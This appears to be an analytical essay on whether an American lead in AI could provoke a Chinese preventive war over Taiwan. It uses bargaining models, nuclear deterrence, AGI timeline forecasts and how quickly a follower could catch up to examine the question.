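The auction also links the two shifts. If AI reduced the likely Chinese retaliation from hundreds of warheads to a few, a president might accept more risk over Taiwan but still not dare to attack the mainland. Beijing could then lose its leverage in the Taiwan dispute while the Chinese state remained safe. Fearon's North Korean example suggests that this effect may be small. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it has not been able to make the Kim regime give up its nuclear programme.

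### Who gains from AI in the Taiwan Strait

Fearon accepts that AI could decide contests over what he calls marginal territory, which a nuclear-armed state may want but does not need to survive. Azerbaijan's early use of drones similarly helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Goldstein and Salib likewise expect a nuclear power that loses the AI race to remain able to defend its own territory but not to police distant regions. For China, the equivalent loss could be Taiwan. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would probably accept more nuclear risk over it than over a distant island.

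Whether AI would lower Beijing's chance of success depends partly on which side has to move. An invasion fleet must cross the open strait, where better sensors and cheap drones can find and hit it. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders generally, because attackers expose themselves as they advance. If he is right, Beijing's chance could fall even if China kept up with American AI, since both sides would have weapons that are better at stopping an invasion. A blockade would reverse the roles, because ships supplying Taiwan would have to cross under Chinese fire.

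Better targeting could also help China. Fearon's example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese missiles already threaten American air bases in the western Pacific, which cannot move. He thinks the United States and its partners could protect their missiles in the same way as nuclear forces, by spreading them among submarines, trucks and bombers, but that would take time.

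Cyber operations could help either side. When a radar fails, its operators may not know whether it was hacked or malfunctioned. Fearon thinks such doubts could make war slightly less likely when both sides are equally vulnerable, because they make any complex operation riskier to start. They would add more risk to an amphibious landing than to most operations, because ships, aircraft and troops must arrive in the right order. But if the United States could protect its own networks and disable China's, its existing forces would immediately become much more effective. Of the three applications, this one-sided advantage looks most likely to greatly reduce Beijing's chance of success.

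Recent assessments suggest that, apart from AI, the local balance is moving towards China. Air University's *US, China, and Russia Integrated Deterrence and Escalation Management* finds that American industry lags China in production volume, even where American technology is better. The US Navy is retiring its Ohio-class guided-missile submarines between 2026 and 2028. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of *The Arsenal of Democracy*, by Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem, a war would probably open with each side trying to blind the other's satellites and sensors. American private satellite networks lead the world, but China could attack their weak points, and Chinese industry could replace China's losses more easily.

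Neither assessment estimates how AI would change the odds. Any American gain from AI would have to cancel the existing trend in Beijing's favor before Beijing's chance began to fall. The US armed forces would also have to be able to use AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone with a wired jaw at a feast. Fearon expects AGI's largest military effects to come from making weapons production far more efficient, a change that requires thousands of decisions by organizations with conflicting interests.

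### Which shift could meet the threshold

The loss of China's nuclear deterrent would easily be a large enough shift. It would endanger the state and remove Beijing's ability to raise the risk of nuclear war over Taiwan, so Washington might win there with few losses. But this is the less likely shift, because the United States would have to find almost every weapon, defeat the rest and trust an operation it could never test.

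A stronger defence of Taiwan is more plausible but less likely to meet the threshold. Beijing would have to start with a reasonable chance of winning, expect fairly light losses from a war, and then see its chance of winning fall by more than 25 percentage points within a year. A smaller fall could be enough if Washington took nearly all the bargaining surplus, but China's ability to raise the nuclear risk would make it harder for Washington to do so.

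Nuclear weapons also weaken the argument that fear for the state's survival would drive China to attack. If China's arsenal can protect it from an American lead in AI, its leaders stand to lose Taiwan but not the state. They have a much stronger motive if the arsenal will soon fail to protect China, but they would be starting a war with a country that can already destroy them. The motive is strongest if they believe that their deterrent is good enough today to keep a war over Taiwan limited and that AI will soon make it useless. They would also have to believe that taking Taiwan would keep their missiles and submarines safe from American AI.

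## How fast the shift would have to come, and which AGI timelines would matter

In the worked example, the same fall in Beijing's chance of winning ruled out any deal if it happened in one year but still allowed peace if it took five. With the extra time, Washington can make concessions, and Beijing can build more missiles or copy American methods.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability extremely rapidly, because rivals could match gradual gains with systems of their own.

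*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. At the rate of progress then, that lag equaled roughly 9 points, and it would equal more than 17 if the rate doubled. But a gap in test scores does not affect the Taiwan Strait until someone turns it into military power.

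### From a better model to a stronger military

Better models first speed up AI research. Engineers then use the resulting models to design weapons and plan operations. Factories have to build the weapons, crews have to learn to use them, and commanders have to move them to the western Pacific and work out how to fight with them.

AI could shorten research and design the most, since much of that work happens on computers, but engineers would still need time to test a new sonar in real seawater. Production and training are likely to take longer. The F-35 fighter took almost 14 years to go from its main development contract in 2001 to its first combat-ready squadron in 2015. If AI had halved that time, a rival would still have had about seven years to respond. Drones are much quicker to build, but armed forces still have to buy them in large numbers and train people to use them.

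Civilian experience also suggests that organizations are slow to benefit from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Some military uses of AI don't require manufacturing new weapons. A model that finds weaknesses in Chinese networks could be useful within weeks, and better targeting software could improve missiles the United States already has. If AI caused a large shift in military power within a single year, it would probably do so through software.

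A shift can be sudden even if it comes after a long delay. If nothing changed for two years and thousands of new drones then reached Taiwan in a few months, Beijing would face a sudden shift with two years' warning. It could use the warning to bargain or prepare countermeasures, but also to attack.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies report large changes in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. At OpenAI, coding agents' share of research compute grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison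 (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures show how much the companies use AI, but not how much faster their models improve as a result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. METR asked six models to speed up a small language model's training, which people had already made many times faster. Each could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report a more favourable result from Anthropic, which compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. The models released in 2025 did better than the staff half the time, and a model from April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time.

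Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year. When efficiency triples, a model trained with the same compute scores about 7 points higher on the Epoch index. For the next tripling to come as quickly without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive for each point.

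Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after its models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they estimate that each point raised productivity by at most about 9 per cent. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent.

The conclusion depends on some uncertain inputs. The economists list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also finds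 that the feedback is getting stronger.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Two months later METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relay METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's report and METR's estimate are compatible if the acceleration is recent, or if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

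AI research could also speed up without weapons development speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Cyber operations share some of that advantage, because an attacker can often test whether an intrusion works. Submarine hunting lacks it, because the navy would rarely learn which submarines it had missed. Better algorithms may also require more chips before they produce better models, and those chips need data centres and electricity. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

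### A calendar for Beijing

Suppose, for illustration, that it is the end of 2026 and Chinese leaders are deciding whether to invade Taiwan to delay American AGI. Assume that China needs a year to prepare the invasion, and that once the war cuts off chips from Taiwan, American companies can carry on for another year with the chips they have. A war that Beijing chose at the end of 2026 would then start to slow American AI at the end of 2028.

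If Beijing expects AGI before then, the war would come too late to prevent it, although a chip shortage might still limit how many copies the United States could run. If Beijing expects AGI in 2036, it loses nothing by putting off the decision until about 2034. In the meantime, the forecast might prove wrong, or the two governments might reach a deal.

Beijing would move before its last chance only because AGI might arrive sooner than expected. The worked example shows roughly how much of that risk it would tolerate. With war costs of 1, fighting now is worth 4. Waiting a year gives Beijing half the stake for that year, worth 0.5, and a war next year that is worth 3.6 today, for a total of 4.1. Waiting therefore gains only 0.1, which a 3 per cent chance of losing everything during that year would cancel. With war costs of 3, the chance would have to be about 17 per cent. Leaders who expect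 low war costs would therefore want to strike well before their last chance, while those who expect very high costs would wait until just before it.

With a two-year margin, a war to delay American AI makes sense only if Beijing expects AGI between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

Beijing might instead want to take Taiwan before AI improves American weapons. That deadline is later because the United States needs time to turn AGI into weapons. Under the table's assumptions, China needs one year to prepare and one year to win, and the two-year margin still applies unless noted otherwise.

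| Purpose of the war | Assumption | Too late if AGI is expected before | No hurry if AGI is expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay American AI | Starting assumptions | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Delay American AI | China needs only three months to prepare | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Delay American AI | American chip stocks last three years | End of 2030 | End of 2032 |
| Delay American AI | Beijing wants a five-year margin | End of 2028 | End of 2033 |
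| Take Taiwan first | AGI improves American forces at once | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Take Taiwan first | AGI takes two years to improve them | Not too late for any future date | End of 2028 |
| Take Taiwan first | AGI takes five years to improve them | Not too late for any future date | No hurry, even if AGI arrives now |

If Beijing believes AGI will arrive in 2027, a war to delay American AI is pointless, but taking Taiwan becomes urgent if the new weapons would follow two years later. If the weapons would take five years, Beijing can wait until AGI exists and see what the United States does with it.

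On the starting assumptions, an invasion of Taiwan would take about two years to affect American AI. If Beijing wanted to stop an intelligence explosion by cutting off chips, it would therefore have to act on a forecast, before the explosion was evident. This also complicates the claim by Rendall and colleagues that a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was evidently undergoing such an explosion.

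### Where current forecasts fall

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human research team without AI. AGI could come somewhat later, but a Chinese government that believed this forecast would probably still conclude that a war could no longer delay American AI in time.

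Their August update shows how such a date depends on a few estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, thought that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He expected that companies would rather lose their human programmers than lose AI once it made programmers 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to double a little over four times to reach that level, which would take about 21 months and put the date in spring 2028. If the extra speed doubled every 3.6 months, as the group estimated from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be late 2027.

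Other forecasters expect to wait longer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. The Institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

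The Metaculus and Institute forecasts predate METR's November estimate, so they may have changed since. But the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the short forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks its AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, but Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable detail. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the two companies.

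On the starting assumptions, a war to delay American AI would probably come too late if the AI Futures forecast is right, while the Metaculus date for general AI and the Institute's dates give Beijing no reason to hurry. Only the weaker Metaculus milestone falls close to the period between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. But these are central estimates, and a forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 may still see a several per cent chance of it arriving in any given earlier year. That chance could justify an early war if war costs were 1, but probably not if they were 3.

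The forecasts are also unstable. Kokotajlo's median date moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward by about a year and a half. A government relying on his forecasts would have seen no need to hurry in January 2026, a case for war in April and, if AGI came soon after a superhuman AI researcher, no point in attacking once November arrived. It would have had about seven months to act, less than the year the example allows for preparing the invasion.

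These dates come from forecasters, most of them American, and Beijing may expect very different ones. *AI 2027* imagined that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made compute a national priority. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this did not seem to have happened, though they added that they are not experts on China. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That would reduce the risk of preventive war, because leaders would have no reason to fight over AGI if they did not expect it.

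### A war that comes before AGI

Leaders who ignore AGI might still start a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay by a writer who claims no expertise on China, criticizes AI forecasters for assuming that any conflict would be largely about AI. China has been building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries, and Xi, who was 72 when the essay appeared, may want unification in his lifetime. Bettors on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, then put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The writer thought the first figure might be a little high.

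Those odds look high compared with the American intelligence agencies' judgement that Beijing has no current plan to invade in 2027. The essay also relied on forecasts that put superintelligence in the 2030s, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates forward. The essay's argument still partly holds, because it depends on when leaders start to take AGI seriously, which may be well after forecasters do.

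A war of this kind could become a preventive war over AI, even though it would not start as one. The essay suggests that leaders in either country might realize the importance of AGI during the fighting and start attacking the other's chip factories and data centres. China could also use a blockade to demand looser export controls or access to Taiwan's chip technology, and a US government that did not yet take AGI seriously might agree.

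## How long the lead would have to last

The United States could keep what it gained from a lead in AI even after losing that lead. Suppose American AI made an attack on Taiwan hopeless for three years, and Taiwan used that time to become formally independent and win wide recognition. China could catch up in AI in the fourth year and still face an independent Taiwan. If Taiwan's status had not changed by then, Beijing would have lost little more than three years of bargaining power.

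How long a lead lasts is also different from how large it is. The United States could stay twelve months ahead of China for a decade. China would match each American capability after a year, but newer ones might keep Beijing's chance of taking Taiwan low for the whole ten years.

### A temporary lead in the worked example

In the worked example, Beijing's chance of winning fell for good. Suppose instead that it recovers after T years, and that bargaining follows current strength, so that each side's share of control over Taiwan rises and falls with its chance of winning a war. Washington then gains only while its lead lasts, and the condition for war becomes

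**δΔ(1−δ^T)/(1−δ) > (1−p) + c_B + δc_U.**

With δ at 0.9, Δ is multiplied by 9 if the lead is permanent but by only about 2.4 if it lasts three years. If war costs each side 1, the shorter lead raises the threshold for Δ from 0.27 to about 0.98. Beijing's chance of victory can fall by at most 0.5, so a deal would be possible even if that chance fell to zero for three years.

| How long the lead lasts | Factor | Fall in Beijing's chance beyond which no deal works | Fall beyond which Beijing attacks if Washington takes the whole surplus from next year |
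|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 2.67 (impossible) | 0.67 (impossible) |
| 3 years | 2.4 | 0.98 (impossible) | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 3.7 | 0.65 (impossible) | 0.16 |
| 10 years | 5.9 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| For ever | 9 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

At these costs, a temporary lead would have to last more than seven years to rule out every deal. A three-year lead could still cause a war if Washington drove the hardest possible bargain and Beijing's chance of winning fell by more than 25 percentage points. With costs of 0.25 for each side, a three-year lead would rule out any deal if that chance fell by more than 40 percentage points.

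### Turning a short lead into a lasting settlement

The length of the lead matters less if Washington can lock in its gains. The original inequality assumes that Washington fights while it is strong and keeps what it wins forever, so the threshold is 0.27 even if the lead lasts a single year. If Washington could keep half of its gain after a three-year lead ended, the threshold would be about 0.42, close to the figure for a ten-year lead with no lock-in.

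Any gain the United States made over Taiwan would outlast its AI lead only if the lead left behind something that kept Beijing's chance of winning a war low or made a reversal very costly. A signed agreement would not be enough, because once China had caught up, it could threaten war again and demand new terms. Weapons are the clearest example of something that could last. If the United States used three years of its lead to fill Taiwan with missiles and sea drones, they would still be there after China had matched the software used to design them, although China could eventually find ways to counter them. Formal independence might also last, because other governments would have recognized it and Taiwan's voters would be reluctant to give it up.

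Washington never secured a binding settlement with the Soviet Union while it had an atomic monopoly. Beijing could take some comfort from this, but a later government that expected to lose its lead might decide to use it while it still could.

If Beijing expects to catch up, Washington's promises of restraint become more useful because, as Patell and Guest point out, they would have to hold only until the strategic situation changed. A president might keep such a promise for three years but cannot bind the next five presidents. Beijing might even expect to overtake the United States. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses and might take a commanding lead. A Chinese leader who agreed would have a strong reason to wait through a short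 period of weakness.

### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is absorbing what the leader has learned. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Gan takes two judgements from the AI Futures Project: the follower starts six months behind, and it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. For both judgements to hold in the model, diffusion must supply about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a figure nobody has measured.

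If the leader keeps advancing, the follower can't overtake it by copying alone. The gap moves towards a size at which both advance by the same amount each month. China could therefore stay close behind American companies for years without overtaking them or falling further behind.

The model also allows a rough comparison of policies. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even without diffusion. On these assumptions, giving China equal access to chips would shorten an American lead by more than better security at American laboratories would lengthen it.

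### What could make the lead last

Some people expect the lead to grow because AI can be used to improve AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the strong version of this view, in which whoever first automates AI research turns even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this feedback could leave rivals behind even if it isn't explosive. So far there is no firm evidence that the feedback sustains itself.

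Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar argument about economies. Suppose two economies follow the same path a year apart. When growth is 3 per cent a year, the leader is 3 per cent larger. If growth speeds up to 100 per cent a year, the leader is twice as large. If growth kept accelerating, the leader's proportional advantage would therefore keep increasing, even though the follower stayed only one year behind.

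An advantage in compute can also compound. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments, find more efficient methods, and use the resulting models to make further improvements. It cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic believes tighter controls could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company has a commercial interest in those controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

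Results so far give less support to the idea that advantages in compute and money compound. American private investment in AI was about 12 times China's in 2024 (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*) and about 23 times China's in 2025 (based on figures in The Next Web 2026), yet the best Chinese models stayed close behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports one explanation, that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it.

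Export controls work by keeping the follower short of compute. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that Huawei's 2022 AI chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of controlled chip components for Huawei before Washington tightened the rules. In 2026 Anthropic listed two more leaks: American prosecutors had charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models on American chips in South East Asia. Export law covered chip sales but not remote use, a gap that the Commerce Department began to close in November.

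American companies can also restrict access to their models. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. This makes a model much harder to copy because outsiders cannot collect its answers. However, the company loses sales, and a model that few people can use contributes less to American growth.

### What could make it short

In distillation, a company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its accusations need some caution, but the White House has also issued a memo on the problem.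 Distillation still requires a good deal of compute, and it cannot copy a model that a company uses only internally. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with such a model.

A follower can learn from published research which methods work and skip the failures. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is nearly enough. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Amodei accepts that R1 essentially replicated o1, but argues that this was unusually easy because the method was new and nobody had yet spent much on it. He estimates that DeepSeek's underlying model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Abiri reads the same episode as proof that clever methods can overcome a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek published its methods, so the leader can also adopt them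 and run them on more chips.

Open-weight models reveal more than published research does. Their developers release the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough compute can run and adapt the model. Abiri reports that developers released about two-thirds of the major new models of 2023 openly. This channel may be narrowing. According to The Next Web, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent in the spring of 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now keep their best models to themselves too.

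A spy who stole the weights of an unreleased model could close the gap overnight. Delaney thinks China may count on such theft, or on rapid imitation, even when an intelligence explosion is well under way. He adds that even with the same model, China might lack the compute to compete. Abiri cites milder public evidence, a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its AI development.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them, and the law generally lets them use it. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China, which gave many of those who knew American methods a reason to consider taking them home. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg 2026) reports, from a Stanford study, that the flow of experts to the United States has since slowed to a trickle. This leaves American companies with less foreign talent, but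 in the long run it also leaves fewer people to take American methods back to China.

These channels have kept China close while AI has advanced at roughly the pace of human research. They would be less reliable if the leader suddenly moved much faster.

### Whether a lead of months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in his essay series that a lead of even months in superintelligence could bring an overwhelming military advantage, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*. Abiri argues that leads in AI last only months, which makes them a poor reason to abandon safety rules, though he accepts that a year of superiority might be very valuable if it brought decisive strategic benefits.

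The best defence of Aschenbrenner's claim is that copying would not speed up as much as the leader's progress. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at human speed, so spies would not become a hundred times faster if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster. Gan's model also shows that if the leader speeds up while the follower's own research and the rate of copying stay the same, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the leader's speed.

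Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when a head start is decisive, although between rival AI systems rather than states. The leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. If China were six months behind and then needed nine months to secure its networks, an American attack that took less than 15 months to prepare would succeed. A decisive lead could therefore be much shorter than the time needed to prepare the attack. But they define a successful attack as one that permanently disempowers the victim, so they assume lock-in rather than show it. They also assume the follower starts with no defence, whereas China already has nuclear weapons.

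Critics reply that weapons take longer to build than the lead would last. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which an algorithm alone cannot supply. But slow production does not remove the lead. If both countries took three years to build a new weapon and China started six months later, the United States would still have it six months earlier. China would, however, have two and a half years to prepare a defence before the American weapon arrived, using AI as good as the models that designed that weapon. If Chinese factories could build their version in two and a half years, the two countries would finish at the same time.

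Cyberattacks are the exception because they need no new factory. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", but its examples include coordinating swarms of drones, which also requires drones and trained crews. China could repair most of the damage from a cyberattack, so a lead of months would be most dangerous if the United States used it to cripple China's AI development. That would prolong the lead by stopping China from catching up. But holding Taiwan would not protect data centres in mainland China from such an attack.

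## How visible the shift would have to be, and what Beijing could measure

Beijing would have a reason to attack over an American lead in AI only if Chinese leaders expected one, rightly or wrongly. In the worked example, both governments knew exactly how far Beijing's chance of winning would fall, and when. No government knows anything close to that about the effects of AI, and the risk of war changes when one side has to guess.

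### War on suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) observes that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, not from economic growth. In its model, peace holds if the rival can see that decision, because a state will not start an arms programme that it expects to provoke a preventive war. When the rival cannot see it, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal its new weapons once it is too late to stop them. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes against a state that was not arming. Such mistakes become more likely when preventive war is more effective, since a state that can easily remove a threat will act on weaker evidence.

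Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium and experts at the Department of Energy thought were for rockets. UN inspectors returned that November and found no active programme, but Iraq had deceived inspectors in the early 1990s, so many American officials assumed it was hiding its weapons well. Investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left this in doubt partly to deter Iran. Washington had other motives, including a wish to remove Saddam, so fear of hidden weapons does not explain the whole war.

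Chips are hard to interpret for the same reason as the tubes, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to run a shopping assistant or plan a missile attack. But the Bush administration expected a quick victory over a weak country, which Beijing could not expect in Taiwan. American investigators could also search Iraq once it was occupied, whereas a Chinese army in Taipei would learn very little about work in San Francisco laboratories.

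The theory's reassuring claim, that a threat of war can deter a build-up, does not fit AI well either. A Chinese threat could deter an American build-up only if Washington decided whether to build. American companies do most of the AI development, for profit, and would do much of it even if the armed forces had no interest. Washington could order them to stop, but it would first have to believe that China would start a war over a product with so many civilian uses.

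### Attacking a programme that is nearly finished

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state with patchy intelligence about a rival's nuclear programme. The rival has to master a series of technical steps, each of which takes a random amount of time. Early on, the state does better to wait, because the rival is unlikely to finish soon. It attacks if it learns that the rival has nearly finished. It may also attack without new intelligence, because it grows more suspicious over time that the rival is close.

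Suppose a programme has two steps, and the rival has a 30 per cent chance of mastering each in any year that it tries. It can master both in the same year, so at the start it has a 9 per cent chance of finishing within a year. If five years pass without a nuclear test or any news of the programme, the watching state should think it 60 per cent likely that the rival has mastered the first step. The chance that the rival finishes in the next year is then about 22 per cent, so the danger has more than doubled without any evidence of progress.

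Bas and Coe find that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of it, explain how most confrontations between proliferators and possible attackers turned out. Better monitoring makes a possible attacker more patient, which prevents some mistaken wars. But it does not always make war less likely overall, and it can encourage proliferation.

A country that builds a nuclear bomb usually tests it, and everyone then knows it has one. AGI has no equivalent test, so Beijing could miss the final step or believe it had happened when it had not. Beijing also could not wait for that step before deciding, because on the timeline set out earlier, a war meant to slow American AI would take about two years to have any effect. It would therefore have to choose while the evidence was still weak.

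### How sure Beijing would have to be

Doubt enters the worked example through q, Beijing's probability that the shift will come. If the shift does not come, Beijing's chance of winning stays where it is. No deal can then prevent war if

**δqΔ/(1−δ) > (1−p) + c_B + δc_U.**

The chance of the shift (q) and its size (Δ) affect Beijing's motive to strike only through their product. With war costs of 1 for each side, a 53 per cent chance of losing 50 percentage points gives Beijing about the same motive as a certain loss of 27.

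The table assumes the worst case for Beijing, in which AI would end its chance of victory, so Δ is 0.5. The last column also assumes that a stronger Washington would leave Beijing no more than it could get by fighting, and that Beijing would give up without a war once it had no chance of winning.

| War costs to each side | Probability of the shift above which no deal works | Probability above which Beijing attacks if Washington takes the whole surplus next year |
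|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 17% |
| 2 | 96% | 26% |
| 3 | No probability is high enough | 44% |

If war losses would be small, Beijing can rationally attack when the shift is only slightly more likely than not. If they would be twice as large, Beijing has to be almost certain of the shift before a generous American offer would fail to prevent an attack. The middle column assumes the most generous offer possible, but a Chinese leader who expected no generosity would attack with much less certainty.

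*Peaceful Uncertainty* also finds that uncertainty about future power tends to make war less likely. In its model, states do not know how power will shift and must estimate it from their own and their rival's past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in models where everyone foresees the shift. Beijing would probably keep its estimate of the shift low as long as American progress looked like a continuation of the past. Relying on past data would also make Beijing slow to recognize an intelligence explosion, which those data would not predict.

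Beijing can also wait for better evidence. Suppose it receives half the stake each year in peacetime, thinks the shift is 60 per cent likely, and will know for certain in a year. If war reduces its payoff by 1, attacking now is worth 4. Waiting is worth 4.46, provided Beijing can still fight next year on today's terms. Most of the gain comes from the 40 per cent chance that the shift isn't coming, in which case Beijing avoids an unnecessary war.

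If Beijing waits a year, it may lose its chance to attack. It should still wait unless it sees more than about a 21 per cent risk that, if the shift is real, the chance will be gone by then. At war costs of 2, that threshold rises to 57 per cent. If Beijing were already 90 per cent sure the shift was real, it would learn less by waiting, and at war costs of 1, a 6 per cent risk would be enough to make it attack at once.

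In practice, no evidence would settle the question within a year, so these figures overstate the value of waiting. Beijing could prepare an invasion while it waited, so that it could attack sooner if the news was bad, but Washington would probably notice the preparations and reinforce Taiwan.

### Whether ambiguity makes war more likely

Strategists in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether uncertainty over AI is dangerous or helpful. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or what they would tolerate. She compares this to the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer if governments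 could follow it through published test results, the amount of computing in use and companies' disclosures about their models. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, much longer than several of the forecasts discussed earlier. If it comes sooner, the murky period will be shorter, but governments will also have less time to agree on what to disclose. She recognizes that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that discloses while its rival does not may lose an advantage.

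Her remedy, better information, would calm Beijing if the American lead is smaller than it fears. But if the lead is about to make Taiwan impossible to take, better information would raise q towards 1 and strengthen the motive for war.

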